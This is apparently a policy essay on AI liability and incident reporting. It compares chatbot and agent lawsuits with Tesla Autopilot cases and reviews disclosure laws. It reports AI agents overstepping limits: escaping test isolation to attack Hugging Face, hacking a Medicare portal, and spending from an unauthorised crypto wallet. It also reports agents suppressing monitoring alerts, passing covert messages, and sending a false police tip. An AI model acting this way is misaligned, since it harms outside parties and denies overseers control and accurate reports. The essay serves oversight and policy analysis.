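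An app's design will be hard to separate from its words. A missing age check is clearly design, but a model's tendency to agree with its users comes from how the company trained it and appears only in what the model writes. The state attorneys general object to this tendency, which they say OpenAI used to build dependency. Carmakers have no equivalent free-speech defence for driving errors such as braking too late, though Tesla raised the First Amendment over its advertising.

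### Raine and the terms-of-use defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death. TechSpot reported that the company attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" and argued that he had broken its terms of use. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The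 family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Tesla won the Hsu trial with a similar argument, that the driver had ignored clear instructions. The weakest claim in OpenAI's list appears to be that the use was "unforeseeable", because a company that forbids a use has already foreseen it. The 100 referrals can help either side, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Raine to get help but also that it repeatedly detected a danger and continued the conversation. George McGee's 23 strikeouts gave the Miami jury the same kind of evidence about Tesla. But a chatbot that cuts off a suicidal teenager may leave him with nobody to talk to, whereas a driver locked out of driver assistance goes back to ordinary driving.

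The terms are a weaker defence against people who never accepted them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal one alleges that it contributed to his. Like the couple on Card Sound Road, Adams had not agreed to any terms. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal case until the state case finished, according to Daily Journal (2026).

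Causation is harder to prove in these cases than in most car crashes. Crash investigators know that a car hit something and can recreate the collision on a track, but a suicide usually has many causes, and a shooting involves another person's decision. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. However, a saved chat records everything the system told the user, which is more than a car's crash data reveals about a driver's state of mind.

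A San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, on 30 January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member committee to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Nobody has reported a trial date or a ruling on the merits.

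Because the cases are coordinated, the plaintiffs share discovery, and OpenAI would have to settle with nearly all of these families to end access to its files. Tesla could end access in a single Autopilot case by settling it.

### Safety changes after lawsuits

| Event | Safety change that followed |
|---|---|
| Garcia sues, October 2024 | Character Technologies announces a notice after an hour of use and clearer reminders that its characters aren't people. A year later it bans open-ended chats for under-18s |
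| Raine's family sues, August 2025 | OpenAI publishes planned safeguards the same day, then announces parental controls and alerts to parents about a teenager in distress |
| A woman sues over an alleged stalker, April 2026 | A judge orders OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI promises more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring |

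OpenAI published its safeguard plans the same day the Raine family sued, so it must already have been working on some of them. The lawsuit may have affected the timing and publicity more than the engineering. In September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter 14 months later.

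The court order in the stalking case works like a driver lockout imposed by a judge. But OpenAI had already suspended the account, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, the company also promised the changes before any state sued over the attack.

California's *Ault* decision allows evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases, so a jury hearing the Raine family's strict liability claim against OpenAI could learn about the parental controls the company later added. The *Ault* majority expected manufacturers to make such changes even if juries could hear about them, and OpenAI did so.

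### Approving an agent's actions

Supervising an agent is closer to supervising a car, because the user is responsible for actions as well as text. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, in which the agent asks before doing something risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

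Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its prompts. That figure proves little by itself, because if one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99%. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which testers faced commands already known to be dangerous. The software vendor Hyrax summarised the results.

| | People reviewing prompts | Automatic classifier |
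|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Share blocked early in a session | About 17% | Steady throughout |
| Share blocked after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | Steady throughout |

A person checking the classifier's approvals would add very little. If the two made their mistakes independently, the person would catch 13.6% of the 11% that got through, or about 1.5 more of every 100 dangerous commands. Anthropic used the comparison to justify a change to its own product, so outside replication would be valuable. It published the data on human failure when the data favoured its new feature, which fits the prediction that companies volunteer figures that help them.

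According to Hyrax, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they seem to read a plan carefully and then approve the individual steps without much review.

Other studies have found similar problems with user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that such problems played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. Software workers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit rather than growing trust.

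The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study likewise learned mostly to satisfy the car's alerts, and clicking "approve" takes even less effort. But experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often, even though they also approved actions automatically more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

Unlike a car, an agent can wait for its user. McGee had 1.65 seconds to react after Autopilot shut off, whereas a user can take ten minutes over a prompt. But a user may have no idea what the script behind a routine-seeming command will do, whereas a driver who looks up can see the parked car.

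A developer that knows from these measurements that people miss most dangerous commands can't easily argue in court that a user's click made the user responsible. Under the risk-utility test, a plaintiff could also point to the classifier as a reasonable alternative design that at least one company already sells. Hyrax reported that Anthropic's Enterprise customers have to switch the classifier on, so they depend on manual review by default.

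Ordinary users may get something closer to a geofence by setting their own limits on AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which people without software backgrounds set plain-language rules about consequences such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things. In effect, each user defines the operational design domain, which the developer had not done.

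### When the company is the only supervisor

In July 2026, about 700 agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was testing the agents and had meant to isolate them from the internet. It learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. OpenAI has no user to share the blame with, because no customer had agreed to supervise these agents.

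California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of the incidents before investigators asked.

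OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Those publications have become part of the case against OpenAI. Bonta cites the company's report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The eight states that sued in October cite its admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate count about agent testing. These complaints give companies a reason to publish less research on their own failures. Companies also have a reason to promise less, since the states treat OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing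 power to safety research as part of a façade.

The possible fine depends on how a court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. Neither remedy requires an injured person to prove that a particular statement influenced them, the requirement that defeated the misrepresentation claim in Miami.

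### Leaders' warnings as evidence

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence and building AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had responded by the next day.

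Much of the evidence comes from the defendants' own leaders. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits quote the following warnings:

- Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world".
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%.
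- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".
- Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." These plaintiffs quote executives because they think the executives told the truth about the danger, whereas the plaintiffs in the Tesla cases quoted Musk to show that he had exaggerated how safe the cars were.

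The suit could discourage AI companies from speaking frankly about risks. Amodei's estimate is much more useful to the plaintiffs than Mark Zuckerberg's milder remark that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", so the company that speaks most frankly gives them the best evidence. A lawyer advising a chief executive would probably prefer Zuckerberg's wording.

The effect is probably small in this case. The plaintiffs want an order halting all five developers, which would hurt a company whether or not it had disclosed risks. Silence also offers limited protection, because the law can hold a company responsible for what it should have known, and scientists outside these companies have published similar warnings. Anthropic had another reason to disclose risks to investors, since shareholders can sue a company that leaves a major known risk out of its share offering documents.

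Most of the quotations are also general forecasts, some of them a decade old. They show that a leader thought a technology was dangerous, but not that the company knew its safeguards for a particular model were inadequate. The unanswered NTSB letter hurt Tesla because it named a specific precaution that Tesla could have taken. If the nonprofits can show that a developer identified a specific failure and went ahead anyway, a ruling against it would rest on what it knew. Otherwise, a ruling based on the warnings would mostly punish people for giving them. California's use of OpenAI's monitoring research is a more serious threat to candour, because the company could have kept those findings private.

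### How much liability?

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 for making developers strictly liable for certain harms from advanced AI. He is mainly concerned with harm that no court award could repair. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave nobody to sue. Weil proposes punitive damages in cases where the harm was smaller but could have been far worse.

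Suppose an incident does $1 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was $1 billion, and under Weil's approach the company might pay roughly that much, which would give it a strong reason to prevent the next incident. But the probability is hard to estimate. If a jury put it at one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $10 million, and no one has a record of past catastrophes to check the jury's estimate against.

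Others worry more about what liability discourages, as NetChoice did in the brief it joined for Tesla. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that private bodies, overseen by the government, should certify AI developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. They would follow standards they could read in advance instead of facing unpredictable juries. But the protection would also prevent discovery in many cases, and much of what the public knows about Tesla came from discovery. To make up for this, the certifying body would have to demand the documents that plaintiffs' lawyers would otherwise have found.

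Weil's proposal would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. If a company faced a $1 billion award for a near miss and had a 20% chance of being caught hiding it, silence would cost an expected $200 million. The penalty for concealment would have to push the total above $5 billion to make reporting cheaper.

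## Incident reporting by general-purpose AI developers

In 2026, lawsuits gave OpenAI and Anthropic good reasons to keep quiet about their agents' misbehavior. Both companies still published many accounts of it, including some incidents that no outsider had noticed. But they usually found the incidents weeks or months after they happened, and they mostly decided for themselves what to report and when.

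### What developers publish

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model, what went wrong and what safeguards it added. Much of what the public knows about misbehaving agents comes from these cards. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* used an AI agent to search public documents for individual incidents described in enough detail to assess. Of the 24 it includes, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the 21 came from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and only one from the card for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos may have misbehaved more, or Anthropic may have looked harder and reported more.

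OpenAI opened a separate disclosures page after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 16 September it published six cases and a procedure for future ones in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. (Misalignment here means that a model ignores instructions or does things its developer didn't authorise.) Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. The people with the most urgent need to know are therefore on the slowest schedule, although OpenAI says it may send out an initial notice first.

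By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after bypassing its access controls. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. OpenAI quoted the model's written reasoning, which explains its behavior in more detail than any crash report explains a car's. In it, the model considered whether it had permission and then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

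Anthropic made its main disclosure on 9 October, in a report on unintended actions its models took on real websites. The models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that the owners sold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

### Finding an incident and telling somebody

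| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| An OpenAI model spends money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

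OpenAI told an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament after a senator asked for them.

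OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It waited about four weeks, then emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September without mentioning the breach.

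The government was responsible for some of the delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). After OpenAI apologised for both the breach and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), Albanese called the company constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

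Anthropic was quicker once it had found its problem. It had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for tips, and Claude submitted one saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic explained that it had banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but hadn't ruled out forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that nobody knew about it until Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

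Both incidents took 83 days to become public. Detection took at most 54 days at OpenAI, which had logged the breach by 12 August, and 72 at Anthropic. A tight reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the remaining time, at least 29 days for OpenAI and 11 for Anthropic.

In a third incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The public learned of this from a news report in early September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki an example of misalignment like others it had already published, and that the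 AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

Treating the event as research is partly reasonable, because a model that leaves messages for other models is interesting to researchers whether or not it harms anyone. But the website belonged to someone else, so the event could also be classified as a security incident. A company that can choose either classification has a reason to pick the one with no reporting deadline. Tesla had a similar choice between a recall and an ordinary software update.

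### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have passed laws that make developers report serious incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Similar models from large developers | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
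| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
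| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum European penalty would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 excludes most of what the companies published. Losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophe counts, but the law defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fortune (2026) wrote in September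 that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the wiki. That overlooks SB 53, but it is close to correct in practice because the law's definition is so narrow.

The federal government could also displace these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so SB 53 binds developers unless a court or Congress sets it aside.

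The European deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, although Fortune attributes them to the Act. The code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed it, which makes its complaint about the lack of a standard less convincing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses both legal terms, "serious incidents" and "critical safety incidents". Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has not accepted its deadlines, but it still has to report serious incidents.

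If each law had covered the Medicare breach and the deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the European code and 27 August in California. It emailed Australia on 10 September. But a report to any of these authorities wouldn't necessarily have reached Services Australia. A carmaker that recalls a car has to write to its owner, but the incident laws don't require developers to tell the organisation whose computers an agent broke into. Other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, might require developers to notify that organisation.

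California also fines large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, point out that lawmakers increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account. As with Tesla's manual in the Miami case, specific commitments carry a legal risk, because a company is less likely to violate a framework that promises little.

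### The Commission's inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which describes Euronews' reporting, the office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three outside organisations during testing. The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected anyone in the EU.

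Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

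If the exemption does apply, the law has a large gap, because developers often test internal models without the safeguards they put on released products. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was one of these models. NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids this gap by covering crashes on public roads, whether the car is a prototype or a product. A similar AI rule would apply whenever an agent reached a computer that didn't belong to its developer.

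### Do companies that say less fare better?

In the short run, developers that disclose more probably do attract more scrutiny. Reports of the Commission's inquiry name only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that published the most, and the states suing OpenAI quote its admissions. The catalogue of 24 public incidents contains none from Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, which could mean that their agents behave better, or that these companies look less carefully for incidents or don't disclose them. Companies also shared two incidents anonymously with the catalogue's researchers, so at least some developers know of more incidents than they publish under their own names.

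The Philadelphia tip is the clearest example of disclosure hurting a company. Hugging Face would have learned of the attack on its systems whatever OpenAI did, but the police did not know that a machine had written to them. If Anthropic had said nothing, the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder. Reporting it brought the company national news coverage and a public rebuke.

This is also evidence against the prediction that companies disclose bad news mainly when forced to. It may be partly because one disclosure led to another. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and Anthropic published three incidents just over a week later. Grossman's model of voluntary disclosure predicts something like this, because each seller's openness makes the next one's silence look worse. But the process seems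 to have stalled after two companies. Buyers in Grossman's model notice when a seller leaves information off a label, while AI customers may not notice that a developer has never published an incident.

Withholding information can also seriously harm a company. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permit in 2023 after it failed to tell regulators promptly that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI declined to tell two members of Congress whether it knew of other incidents like the one involving Hugging Face. When the wiki story broke, reporters wrote about what its leaders had known as well as what the agents had done. No AI regulator has yet taken a general-purpose model off the market for late reporting, so a developer today has less to fear than Cruise did.

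Some developers also have a strategic reason to publish, because a company that writes the first reporting procedure has a good chance of shaping any later mandatory one. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped the company's reports would inform shared standards and regulations.

### Crash reports and agent logs

In the Miami case, the plaintiffs eventually recovered the crash data from the wrecked car because Tesla didn't hold the only copy. Victims of an AI agent have access to less evidence. Services Australia could examine its own server, which might show what the agent did there, but the agent's instructions and reasoning were on OpenAI's computers.

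Outsiders have seen some of these records by invitation. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, and published one transcript in full. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two independent research firms published their own accounts of the attack alongside OpenAI's. These checks go further than anything Tesla has allowed on Autopilot. But the AI companies chose when to allow them, whereas NHTSA doesn't give carmakers that choice.

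General-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent of mileage for calculating incident rates either. Anthropic's first search covered only security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A later, much broader search found four in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower. Neither figure is wrong, but a company could choose whichever suited it, much as Tesla compares its mostly motorway miles with everyone else's driving.

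For AI incidents, a useful count would probably cover actions that could affect outsiders, such as runs with live internet access. A regulator would have to define a run, since one may last a minute and another several days. Even then, a developer that tests its models in dangerous situations, as a careful developer should, would look worse than one that doesn't.

Crash-reporting rules also rely on events that an outsider can recognise, such as an airbag going off or a trip to hospital, whereas identifying misalignment requires judgement. OpenAI labelled two of its four October cases "critical" on its own scale, and an automated grader assessing the hospital data case marked some of the responses as correct. In another case, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

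Some AI incidents leave traces that a regulator could look for, as NHTSA does with unreported crashes. Outside testers can find others, as two of OpenAI's testing partners did before OpenAI (2026) described the incidents in August. But nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its models used an internal software store to pass messages to each other during training. Public databases don't fill this gap. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor, but its entry on the OpenAI breaches, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), relies on press coverage, so it can't reveal anything journalists haven't already found.

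### Proposals for better reporting

One common proposal is a safe harbour, which would reduce or waive a company's penalties if it reported promptly. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's late crash reports shows why this might help, because a company that searches its old records risks scrutiny it could have avoided by not looking. OpenAI and Anthropic took the same risk when they reviewed old transcripts.

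A good safe harbour would excuse the time an incident went unnoticed, if the company was seriously looking, but not any delay in reporting it once found. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have been excused for the weeks before 12 August but not for the 29 days after it. The safe harbour should also require the company to stop the dangerous practice, since Southwest Airlines kept flying uninspected planes after making a voluntary disclosure. Both AI companies might have met that condition, because OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, and Anthropic has suspended it for internal evaluations. A safe harbour can't restore lost customers or a damaged reputation, which in many cases will be the greater harm from disclosure.

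Protected reports would go further by keeping a company's disclosures out of lawsuits, which would address the complaint that California is using OpenAI's own monitoring research against it. But reports can be protected from use in court and still be public, and the evidence from driving is much less favourable to secrecy. Tesla's redactions may have kept some families from learning that Autopilot was on, while Ford and GM publish nearly all of their crash narratives without any special protection.

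California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, which will help researchers but not a victim who wants to know whether an AI agent caused a particular breach. It would be better to publish the facts of each incident and protect only the company's analysis of what went wrong, roughly as American law treats NTSB reports. But a jury that can't see the analysis may never learn that the company understood the danger, and such knowledge was the basis for punitive damages against Tesla.

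The driving cases support mandatory logs most strongly, because in both Katy and Miami the car's data helped to show what had happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. A rule would need to require some monitoring too, because OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for weeks before anyone there noticed it. It would also need a penalty for losing the data, such as the EU's presumption that a product was defective if its maker won't disclose the evidence.

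The main objection to a reporting rule is privacy, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want an investigator to read. This objection is weaker for internal tests, where most of the published OpenAI cases occurred, because there was no customer conversation to protect. A rule could cover internal tests first and extend to customers' agents only when they act on somebody else's system.

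Insurers could also require incident reports as a condition of cover. Car insurers have informed the public about driver assistance through IIHS's ratings and through claims data that don't depend on what carmakers choose to report. But the claims data cover large numbers of similar crashes, whereas AI developers have had few incidents, and those differ greatly. Insurers also have no particular reason to publish what a client tells them in confidence. An insurance condition might get a developer to fix its monitoring before the next policy year, but Services Australia would still have depended on an email to learn of the incident.
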